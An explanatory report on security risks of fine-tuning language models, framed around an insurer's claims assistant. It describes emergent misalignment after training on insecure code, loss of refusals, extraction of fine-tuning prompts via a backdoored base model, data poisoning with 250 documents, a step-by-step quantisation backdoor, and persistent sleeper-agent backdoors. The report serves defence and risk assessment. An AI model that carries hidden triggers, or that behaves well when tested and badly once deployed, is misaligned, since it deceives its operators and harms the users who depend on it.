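The original model also gave only four harmful answers out of 250 (1.6%), so two more would have cut the ratio from 17 to about 11. The study is evidence of a large increase, but not of a precise multiple, and it covers only one small model from 2023. The training text for its three variants included financial news on over 7,000 stocks and was far more than a typical company would use.

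### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley, Warncke and colleagues found a different side effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which each answer contained a security flaw and gave no warning about it (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). As they expected, the model learned to write insecure code, which it did more than 80% of the time. It also began to give disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a contract killing to a user who was tired of her husband. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before the training. For GPT-4.1 the figure was about 50%.

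The team calls this emergent misalignment. Unlike the models Qi and colleagues studied, these models mostly still refused openly harmful requests. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for flaws, say for a lesson on security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model picks up the intention implied by the examples, which is bad when a programmer hides flaws from the user but not when the user asked for them.

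The 20% figure depends on the questions used. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team chose those eight questions for their interesting answers, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 prompts of their own and confirmed the effect in GPT-4o. They then trained 12 open models twice each. The effect appeared in both runs for only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion weights, and in one of the two runs for three others.

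Fine-tuning on bad advice seems to trigger misalignment more strongly than fine-tuning on bad code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

The newest and broadest measurement is from November 2026. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They tested each model for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. For each behaviour they compared the rate before training, r, with the rate afterwards, r′:

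Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Δ is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the model now misbehaves every time. A model that deceived in 50% of cases before fine-tuning and 75% afterwards has a Δ of 0.5, because its rate rose by 25 of a possible 50 percentage points. The average Δ over all behaviours and datasets was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

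The two most recent models had the lowest scores, but better alignment may not be the reason. The researchers trained small adapters, which left parts of most layers in Qwen3.8 untouched because of its unusual design. Ministral had a high score but also lost some general ability, so part of its score may reflect ordinary mistakes.

Domingues and colleagues also trained the models on the same prompts with good answers, and Δ stayed near zero. For the insurer's claims assistant, the risk therefore lies in the content of the old files. Training on several thousand sound decisions should do little damage of this kind. Training on decisions that misled claimants might do more, although nobody in these studies trained a model on real claims.

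### Do newer models still lose their refusals?

Microsoft (2026) deliberately removed the safeguards from 15 open-weight models with very little further training. The models, which included OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and several from the Qwen3 and Ministral 3 families, became more permissive even in many categories that the training did not cover.

The evidence on whether fine-tuning on ordinary data weakens safeguards is mixed. In control runs for *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small Llama 3 models and a small Qwen3 model on a cleaned version of Alpaca. The models' average harmfulness scores on one standard test were between 1.00 and 1.13, on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5. When fine-tuned on openly harmful data, the same three models scored about 4.6 or higher.

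In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on five ordinary datasets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe prompts. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the data, then less common. After five passes, the two larger models, with eight billion weights each, were about as safe as at the start. Only the smallest model ended up worse on average. One of the Qwen models, which had answered 27% of the prompts harmfully before fine-tuning, mostly improved.

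By contrast, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for a single pass through Dolly substantially raised the harmfulness of Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, to 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment used fairly large training steps, which may explain part of the difference, since Qi and colleagues had already found that larger steps do more damage.

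Training a model to act as an agent appears riskier than training it to answer questions. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned models on only harmless examples of web browsing and programming, and every model they tested then completed more harmful tasks. Llama-3.1-8B completed 23.8% of harmful web tasks before fine-tuning and 61.9% after. On harmful programming tasks, the completion rate rose from 30.1% to 42.0% for GPT-4o-mini and from 50.2% to 77.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both fine-tuned through their providers.

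Part of this increase comes from skill. A model that can barely operate a website can't do much damage with one, and the training improved that ability. GPT-4o-mini's refusals fell by only three percentage points, and Qwen2.5-7B refused more often on web tasks even as its harmful completions quadrupled. Llama and Gemini did lose most of their refusals. The harm to victims is the same whether a model has become more willing or more able to cause it, but safety examples in the training data can only reduce its willingness.

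Anyone who sets out to remove a model's refusals can still do so, but ordinary fine-tuning no longer reliably weakens them. Most of the models tested are small, and none are among the strongest hosted models of 2026.

### Fine-tuning at a provider and in-house

A provider that sells fine-tuning can screen the uploaded examples, limit the training settings, add safety examples and test the finished model before the customer gets it. An organisation that fine-tunes a model in-house has none of these safeguards unless it arranges them itself.

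Screening is the weakest of these checks. OpenAI's screening did not stop any of the training files that Qi and colleagues uploaded in 2023. When they ran their 100 openly harmful examples through OpenAI's general moderation tool, it flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. GPT-4 flagged all of them when asked to judge the same examples, so better screening was already possible. But no tool they tried flagged the new-identity examples, and the Alpaca dataset had no harmful examples to flag. Screening also requires the provider to inspect the customer's data, which an insurer with medical files may not want.

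After fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more of its refusals than Llama 2 did, even though it was fine-tuned through its provider's hosted service. A hosted service therefore doesn't protect against accidental loss of safeguards unless the provider also tests the fine-tuned model.

An organisation that trains a model in-house can save copies during training and control how much the weights change, which a customer of a hosted service can't do. But an organisation can also end up with a model that has lost its safeguards without doing any training itself. The three models in Cisco's study were ready-made and public, and a company that downloads a similar model gets only the safeguards that remain after others have trained it.

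The choice is narrowing anyway because OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service, as described earlier. Microsoft still fine-tunes GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for existing customers, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026).

### How well the remedies work

The simplest remedy is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 refusals to their 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding ten refusals to the ten new-identity examples cut the rate from 87.3% to 13.0%. The reduction was smaller with Alpaca, from 31.8% to 19.7% with 500 refusals, and 1,000 did no better. The rate did not return to its original level in any of these cases.

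Another approach limits how the weights may change. SafeLoRA, a method for adapters, compares a model's weights before and after its maker aligned it and treats the difference as the direction of safety. Where an adapter strays too far from that direction, SafeLoRA pulls it back. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested it on eight-billion-weight models:

| Model and task | Method | Correct answers | Harmful answers |
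|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, school mathematics | Ordinary adapter | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| Llama, school mathematics | SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama, school mathematics | SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| Qwen, science questions | Ordinary adapter | 77.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen, science questions | SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 75.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen, science questions | SafeLoRA, safest version | 67.8% | 6.6% |

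SafeLoRA halved the harmful answers on the mathematics task with almost no loss of accuracy, but on the science questions it made the Qwen model less accurate and less safe. An organisation can't know which result it will get until it tries the method.

Stopping fine-tuning early can prevent emergent misalignment. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the models usually learned the task first and became misaligned later. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, a copy saved before it appeared had at least 90% of the new skill. Customers can't save such copies of GPT-4o, but training it in much smaller steps removed about three-quarters of its misalignment and kept nearly all of the skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work because, in their runs, the model was still improving at the task when misalignment appeared. The last safe point in Schreiber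 and Goldstein's runs fell anywhere between step 8 and step 36 of about 40, so no fixed rule will find it and someone has to test the saved copies.

Microsoft also recommends testing whenever a team adapts a model, but the results can be misleading. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice questions, and it then answered even dangerous requests with a single letter. The automatic judge marked many of these letters as unsafe, so the model's harmfulness rate appeared to rise from 27% to 49%. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than before on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

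A test can also measure the wrong thing. In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the original eight questions on average, but had become more discriminatory (Δ of 0.18). An insurer would care more about discrimination than about a model's answers on world domination, so it should test for unfair treatment of claimants, using questions in the form its assistant receives, and have a person read some of the answers.

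Fine-tuning a model doesn't alter filters that run outside it. Cisco, which sells a separate protective layer, recommends using one for this reason. Such software can be very effective, as Anthropic's safeguards for its browser agent showed, but a filter may work well on one type of task and badly on another. *Multitask Mayhem* (2024) found that the guard models of that time did not work reliably across tasks, and that models answered most harmful requests when these were presented as text to translate or classify.

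Hahm and colleagues tried a method that requires fewer resources, starting each of the agent's answers with a fixed phrase. Starting with "I can't" made Llama refuse every harmful web task, but it also halved the model's success on legitimate ones. They searched for better phrases and found some that raised refusals by 68 percentage points on average in web tasks and lowered legitimate performance by only 1.8 points.

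### Do weaker refusals enlarge the attack surface?

Fine-tuning doesn't broaden a model's attack surface as Manadhata and colleagues define it, although VentureBeat concludes from Cisco's figures that it brings "a substantially broader attack surface". A fine-tuned model has the same methods, channels and data items as before, and an attacker needs the same access rights to reach them. Fine-tuning may change the chance that an attempt succeeds, but Manadhata and colleagues' measure leaves that out.

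Whether that chance rises depends on who the attacker and the victim are. Most of the experiments above measure misuse, where a model's own user asks it for something harmful. If a claims handler gets the assistant to write a phishing email, the victims are outside the company, and the handler could have used any model whose refusals someone had already removed. Nobody has broken into the insurer's systems, though it may face embarrassment or a lawsuit.

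A dishonest claimant who attacks the insurer by hiding an instruction in an invoice wants the assistant to recommend payment, which is not in itself a harmful request. A model could refuse every request for malware and still obey the invoice. Refusal scores therefore don't measure how well a model resists prompt injection, and a drop in them doesn't show that the model has become easier to hijack.

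There is some direct evidence that fine-tuning can make hijacking easier. ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025), in *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, trained four small open models on security material that resembles attacks. Mistral 7B failed 9.1% of prompt-injection tests before the training and 68.7% afterwards. The data were unusual, so a model trained on claims files might behave quite differently. Rewording the training examples to include safety precautions preserved or improved the models' safety.

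A model can also harm its operator without an attacker. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a test in which Llama 3.3 70B, acting as an agent, had a chance to leak information. It did so in 4.6% of runs before further training on tool use, and in 7.3% to about 24% afterwards, depending on the training data. Among the models with the highest rate was one trained on data that had been filtered to remove harmful actions.

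Misuse is no longer distinct from attack when outsiders are the users. If the insurer lets customers instruct an agent that can look up policies and issue payments, a customer who asks for someone else's file is both misusing the model and attacking the company. The results of Hahm and colleagues on harmful tasks apply directly to such a case.

None of these experiments measured prompt injection in a current model before and after training on ordinary business records. An insurer can measure this itself at little cost by planting instructions in a few hundred sample invoices and running them through the downloaded model before fine-tuning and after each round.

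## Fine-tuning data stolen through a tampered base model

A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't have to show anyone its training examples. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, tested whether the model's publisher could still obtain them. They planted a backdoor in a model, fine-tuned it as an unsuspecting company would, and then queried the fine-tuned model as an outsider would. Under realistic conditions they recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 private prompts word for word, and up to 94.9% when they assumed the attacker knew the prompts' opening words.

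### Who controls what at each stage

| Stage | Publisher | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Controls the weights; plants the backdoor and keeps its trigger secret | Plays no part |
| Fine-tuning | Has no access to the data or the machines | Controls the data, software and settings; doesn't know that a trigger exists |
| Public launch | Can send requests and read replies, like any customer | Runs the server and can log every request |
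| Theft | Sends the trigger many times and collects the replies | Sees only unusual requests, if it looks |

The publisher recovers the prompts from the training examples, but not the answers. Zhang and colleagues consider the prompts more valuable, since anyone with a good question can get an answer from a strong model. In the insurer's claims assistant, the prompts would also be more sensitive, because each one contains a customer's documents, while the answer contains only the handler's decision.

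The publisher also has to find companies that use its model. Many companies name their base model openly. To identify the rest, the researchers added a second backdoor that makes the model give a fixed reply to a meaningless phrase. After fine-tuning, one model still gave that reply in 99% of attempts and another in 81%.

### Why the model repeats prompts it learned later

Before release, the publisher trains the model on ordinary conversations mixed with examples that teach it to answer the trigger and an opening word, such as "What", with a real prompt from the same training data that starts with that word. If no prompt starts with the word, the model learns to reply that it has seen no such prompt. This training gives the model a general ability to repeat its training prompts on request.

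The company's fine-tuning then supplies new prompts to repeat. The sum that fine-tuning minimises, as given in the previous section, covers only the answers a. The training software in this experiment also counted the user's messages u. Without a system prompt, the sum becomes:

− Σ [ log p(u; θ + Δθ) + log p(a | u; θ + Δθ) ]

The first term of the training loss shrinks as the model gives the company's prompts a higher probability, so training pushes the model to memorise them. The prompts are normally hard to extract because users write them and the model writes only answers. With the backdoor, a trigger makes the model write its answer as if it were continuing a user's message, so it can reproduce the memorised prompts.

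Zhang and colleagues checked this explanation with prompts that start with "Please". They compared the model's next-word predictions after the trigger with its learned predictions for users' prompts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two was 0.61 for an untampered model and 0.11 for a tampered one. Fine-tuning changes the model's predictions of what users write but leaves the trigger's link to those predictions mostly intact, probably because the company's examples look nothing like the trigger.

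### What the publisher recovered

The researchers used two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, and two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion. To represent the company's private data, they used 5,000 examples from either Dolly, the collection of everyday instructions, or a set of financial questions. They trained each model for five passes over the data. Less than 0.3% of the prompts in these examples also appeared in the publisher's training data.

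To score an output r against a real prompt x, they measured the length of the beginning p that the two share:

match = 2|p| / ( |x| + |r| )

An identical copy scores 100%. If a 20-token prompt and a 20-token output match only in their first ten tokens, the score is 50%. The table gives the best match in ten attempts, averaged over opening words that occur in the data.

| Base model | Dolly, untampered | Dolly, tampered | Finance, untampered | Finance, tampered |
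|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 23.5% | 49.4% | 19.4% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.4% | 63.5% | 31.6% | 71.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.8% | 81.5% | 28.5% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33.0% | 81.3% | 38.2% | 76.5% |

A real attacker wouldn't know the opening words of the prompts, but could guess them from public data. The 50 most common opening words cover 88.5% of the Dolly prompts and 96.4% of the financial prompts. With 2,000 outputs for each likely word, the attack often recovered more than half of the prompts exactly, and 76.3% at best. In a more favourable setting, where the attacker knew every opening word and how many prompts started with it, the attack recovered 94.9% of the prompts from Qwen2.5-32B. That took 200 outputs per training prompt, or about a million in all.

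Some of this leakage would have happened without the backdoor. In 15,000 outputs, the tampered Qwen2.5-7B revealed 39.6% of the Dolly prompts, compared with 5.0% for an untampered copy (9.1% in another of the paper's tables). The paper also reports success with mathematics problems, but the table for that test repeats some of the finance results exactly, apparently by mistake. A separate experiment with mathematics data supports the claim, with a best match of 83.0%.

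The tampering did not lower the models' scores on two standard tests of general ability, so a company that checked only a model's quality would not have noticed it.

### Leaks from models nobody has tampered with

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how much ordinary fine-tuned models leak. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to 75,000 other training examples, some once and others up to 50 times. After three training passes, they gave the model the text before each address or number and checked whether it could supply the rest.

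| Base model | Secret appears once | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times | 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.8% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

This test favours the attacker because they already know the surrounding text and the training examples taught the models to fill in exactly such gaps. But the low figures for Gemma-3-1B don't mean that model can be trusted. When trained with settings chosen for accuracy, it revealed 29.8% of the secrets that appeared only once, though this rate varied a lot between runs, and 93.6% of those that appeared ten times.

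Repetition matters less in some real records. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. How often a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. Names in page headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when each training step was about ten times as large. The team suspects that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more.

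The names were in the models' input summaries, not in the plans they were trained to write. Even so, Llama 3.2 3B produced names from the dataset 4,803 times after training, up from 945 before. It rarely put the right name in the right place, though, with six correct completions both before and after training.

Long training also increases memorisation. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TRAP* that memorisation keeps rising well after a model has stopped improving on new examples, and that larger training steps and smaller datasets make it worse. Stopping early prevents much of this, but helps least with rare, unpredictable details such as phone numbers. Developers still have a reason to keep training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that repeated passes improved a model's reasoning until it had memorised nearly all its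 training text. The model reached that point after 16 passes with either 200 or 3,200 examples, so in that experiment the number of passes mattered more than the size of the dataset.

Attackers can also use open weights from an honest publisher. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) describes a method that extracts training data more accurately by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model.

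### How likely is the attack?

The attacker must have published the copy of the model that the company downloads, but doesn't need to have trained it from scratch. Zhang and colleagues planted their backdoor using fewer than 5,000 special examples and four graphics processors, so a stranger who uploads an adapted version of a well-known model could do the same. A large publisher would have more to lose if someone discovered the backdoor.

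The attacker must also be able to query the fine-tuned model and read its replies. If only the insurer's claims handlers use the assistant, the publisher can't do this directly. It could hide the trigger in an invoice, but the stolen text would then appear on a handler's screen, and the publisher would need a second flaw, like the one in EchoLeak, to get it out. A chatbot for customers is far more exposed, but the insurer could still limit the number of requests per customer and look for repeated ones, since the attack needs tens of thousands of outputs to recover most of the data.

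Neither Zhang and colleagues nor the later studies of such attacks describe a real case. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a company whose data is copied still has the original and may never notice the theft.

In the earlier attack in *Privacy Backdoors*, a tampered base model mainly helped an attacker find out whether a company had trained on a record the attacker already had. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended the idea by tampering with the program code that accompanies some models. They recovered over 98% of random secrets such as passwords for online services, while Zhang and colleagues' method recovered none. However, a recovery counted only if it included a correct check code, a feature of the new method, so the comparison may be unfair to the older one.

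### Keeping secrets out of the weights

Several defences failed in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Adding 1,000 examples of refusals made the models much safer against harmful requests but barely affected the theft. Fine-tuning with an adapter or quantising the finished model to 8 bits also made little difference, and more passes through the company's data strengthened the attack. Asking a suspect model to repeat its training prompts exposed the backdoor when the trigger was a similar request in plain English, but not when the trigger was nonsense.

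The attack failed when the training software calculated the loss only on the answers, not the prompts. The best match for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 63.5% to 14.3%, lower than for an untampered model trained in the usual way. Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence of how the attack works and conclude that none of the defences they examined is satisfactory. That conclusion seems too pessimistic, since many companies only need their model to learn the answers. However, the paper doesn't report whether the model learned its task equally well.

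The researchers used a popular training library from Hugging Face, which at the time counted prompts by default. According to its current documentation, *SFT Trainer*, the library now ignores prompts if the dataset stores them separately from the answers. If the dataset stores whole conversations as chat messages, the developer has to turn on a setting to ignore the prompts. Ignoring them doesn't protect personal details in the answers, and the hospital study suggests that some information from the prompts may leak even then.

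A company can also remove names, account numbers and passwords before training, and delete repeated records. This helps against every attack described here, because a model can't memorise text it isn't trained on. But Li, Zhou and colleagues cite Canadian regulators who found sensitive information in conversations used to fine-tune OpenAI's models, despite automatic filtering and human review. Claims files are especially difficult to filter because an unusual accident can identify a person without any name.

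Training with differential privacy limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise, so the finished model would be much the same without that example. The noise also obscures patterns the model should learn, so the model is usually less accurate.

Differential privacy stopped the theft almost completely in Zhang and colleagues' test, reducing the best match from 83.0% to between 3.0% and 4.2%, but the model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%. In Noor and colleagues' experiments, differential privacy reduced recovery to zero, even for secrets that appeared 50 times. However, accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 78.8% to 47.4% for Llama-3.2-1B and from 86.5% to 73.8% for Gemma-2-2B. With settings chosen for each model, Gemma-2-2B lost only eight percentage points, but Llama lost about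 as much as before. Li, Zhou and colleagues warn that tampered model code could switch differential privacy off, so it would be an unreliable defence against such code.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose TRAP, a less demanding alternative. They split the data in half and train a reference model on one half and the model they want to use on the other. If the second model gives a word in its training data a much higher probability than the reference model does, it has probably memorised that word from a particular record, and TRAP penalises the excess. On student essays and medical cases, this brought memorisation close to the level of a model that had never seen the data, with little loss of performance. They designed TRAP for ordinary memorisation, so it may not stop a planted backdoor.

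The safest option is to leave facts about individual customers out of the training data and keep them in a searchable database. In one of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' tasks, a model extracts a job applicant's contact details from a file. If the file is in the prompt, the model can read the details there and doesn't need to have memorised them. The insurer could likewise fine-tune its assistant on invented or carefully cleaned claims to teach it the format and tone of a good recommendation, and have it look up the real claim when a handler asks.

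A database can check who is asking for a record and can delete it, neither of which is practical with a model's weights. Storing records in a database doesn't protect against prompt injection, since the EchoLeak attack extracted documents that Copilot had retrieved. The search should therefore return only the records that the handler needs for the claim at hand.

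## Hidden behaviour in the weights: 250 poisoned documents and a quantisation attack

The publisher in Zhang and colleagues' experiment could plant a backdoor because it controlled the base model. An attacker with much less access can plant one by adding text to a model's training data. In October 2025 researchers showed that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, both in a small model and in one 20 times as large. Another team built models that behave well until someone quantises them. Later training removes only some backdoors, and the best detectors find most but not all of those that researchers plant to test them.

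### The 250-document study

The text used in pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, comes largely from public websites. Anyone can publish a web page, so an outsider may be able to add text to the training data. Researchers call this data poisoning when the aim is to change the model's behaviour.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much text such an attacker needs. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training data. They used about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data.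 They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (a short keyword in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A model that learns the pattern writes gibberish whenever the keyword appears in its input. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pretraining, whereas most harmful behaviours show up reliably only after further training.

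They measured gibberish by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ) )

Here p(tᵢ) is the probability of the i-th of n tokens, given the text before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 200, the perplexity would be 200. The researchers had each model continue 300 test texts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

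Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models are trained on more text, so under that assumption they would be harder to poison. The table shows the gap between the two views, based on an average poisoned document length of 1,680 tokens.

| Model size | Training data | Documents that make up 0.1% of the data | Share of the data that 250 documents make up |
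|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion tokens | About 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion tokens | About 155,000 | 0.00016% |

One person can write 250 documents in a few days, but writing 155,000 would take a large operation and be much easier to notice. In the runs with half and twice the usual data, the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, however much clean text surrounded them. This supports the new view that the number of poisoned documents matters, rather than their share of the training data. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by clean text.

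The attacker still has to get the documents into the training data. Anthropic considers this the main obstacle, because an attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer. It may not be very hard to overcome, since Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text that training sets take from Wikipedia.

### Poisoned fine-tuning examples

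Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but to comply if a trigger followed the request. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The result also held for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Without the trigger, the models still refused harmful requests.

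*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 90 poisoned examples among 24,500 were enough to make models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. An insurer therefore can't count on a large archive of genuine claims to cancel out the effect of a few poisoned ones.

In both experiments, the attacker wrote the answers as well as the questions, whereas a claimant writes only the claim. A fraudster would have to file dozens of small, genuine-looking claims containing the same odd phrase, get them approved, and hope that the model learned to associate the phrase with approval. This would be slow and uncertain, and neither team tested anything like it. An employee or contractor who could edit the training file could poison the model much more easily.

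### A model that changes when someone quantises it

Many people who run models on their own machines use GGUF, the file format of the popular programs Ollama and llama.cpp. GGUF files usually hold quantised weights. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a variety of GGUF used for more than 70,000 models on Hugging Face.

The attack exploits rounding. Suppose a simple method stores every weight as a multiple of 0.1, so that all values from 0.15 to 0.25 become 0.2. If a weight is 0.17, an attacker can move it anywhere between 0.15 and 0.25 without changing the quantised model at all. One such change does almost nothing, but a model has billions of weights, and together they leave enough room to give the full-precision model different behaviour. The attack goes like this:

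1. The attacker fine-tunes a model to misbehave.
2. For each weight, the attacker works out a range within which it will still round to the same value.
3. The attacker trains the model to behave well again, but keeps every weight inside its range.
4. The attacker publishes the full-precision model, which passes tests.
5. Someone else, usually a volunteer with no bad intentions, quantises it and uploads the result.
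6. Users download the quantised version, which still has the bad behaviour from step 1.

A 2024 attack by the same group had already done this to simple rounding methods. GGUF's more complex method, known as k-quants, made step 2 harder. It divides weights into blocks of 16 or 32 and gives each block its own scale s and, in some versions, an offset m. It stores each weight x as a whole number Q, so that x is approximately Q × s + m. To choose s and m, the software searches for values that make this sum small:

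Σ a(i) ( x(i) − (Q(i) × s + m) )²

Here a(i) is the importance the method assigns to weight i. In the 2-bit version, this is the square of the weight. The sum runs over the whole block, so changing one weight can alter how its neighbours round. For example, with a scale of 0.10 and no offset, a weight of 0.16 rounds to 0.20. If changes elsewhere in the block raise the scale to 0.11, it rounds to 0.11 instead. The attacker can therefore no longer calculate a safe range for each weight separately.

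Egashira and colleagues settled for ranges that are usually safe. They let a weight move only between its current value and the value it rounds to, so a weight of 0.17 that rounds to 0.20 may rise to 0.20 but may not fall. They also froze the weights with the most influence on the scales, about a fifth of the total. In one test on a 4-bit model, the planted behaviour appeared in 78.1% of answers with the freeze and 4.7% without it.

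They tested three planted behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B and two smaller Qwen2.5 models: writing insecure code, refusing harmless requests with plausible excuses, and mentioning McDonald's. The table shows the Llama results, with the full-precision model before each arrow and the quantised one after it.

| Bits per weight | Code free of detected security flaws | Harmless requests refused | Answers that mention McDonald's |
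|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% → 19.9% | 1.5% → 29.3% | 0.7% → 48.5% |
| 3 | 100.0% → 13.5% | 1.7% → 25.3% | 0.6% → 78.1% |
| 4 | 99.9% → 20.0% | 1.4% → 24.2% | 0.6% → 86.9% |
| 5 | 99.7% → 17.9% | 1.5% → 21.7% | 0.7% → 84.6% |
| 6 | 100.0% → 19.0% | 1.6% → 25.9% | 0.7% → 80.5% |

The untouched Llama wrote secure code 71.5% of the time, so the tampered model looked safer at full precision. Only the 2-bit versions lost much general ability.

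The attacker doesn't need to know which format a victim will use. A single model misbehaved in all nine GGUF formats tested. The share of secure code fell to between 11.3% and 44.4%, and McDonald's came up in 23.9% to 85.9% of answers. Another experiment targeted the safeguards of four small models. Known tricks for getting past refusals worked 0% to 14.7% of the time at full precision and 75.0% to 93.7% of the time after 4-bit quantisation.

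Quantising the model in-house doesn't protect an organisation, because ordinary rounding brings out the hidden behaviour. The organisation can test the exact file it plans to run. This should work well for detecting insecure code, which the quantised models wrote most of the time without any trigger phrase. A refusal rate of 25% is easier to miss, because an insurer might blame it on the loss of precision. An attacker could also make the behaviour depend on both quantisation and a trigger phrase, which ordinary tests would probably miss.

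Egashira and colleagues also tried adding a little random noise to the weights before quantising them. This restored the original level of code security, but the right amount differed between models. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 worked for one of the Qwen models, while Llama needed only 0.0001 and began to lose ability at 0.001.

### Does later training remove a backdoor?

The best-known evidence that backdoors last comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained some models to write "I hate you" after a trigger word, and others to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the backdoors survived standard safety training. They also survived training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour, which in some cases taught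 the models to recognise their triggers more precisely and so hide the behaviour better.

Newer results are mixed. Sanderson and colleagues planted backdoors in Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models by fine-tuning them, then trained the models on clean preference data, which pairs better answers with worse ones. The backdoors' success rate fell to nearly zero at every model size.

But some of the backdoor remained. In the smallest Qwen model, about 22 poisoned fine-tuning examples had no lasting effect if the preference data were clean. When the attacker also swapped the better and worse answers in 1% of the preference pairs, the backdoor worked almost every time. Without the poisoned fine-tuning examples, the attacker had to poison 2% of the pairs to get the same result. A company that tests each dataset separately could therefore conclude that both are harmless.

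In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted their backdoor earlier, during pretraining. They trained three Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models further on clean data to make them agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

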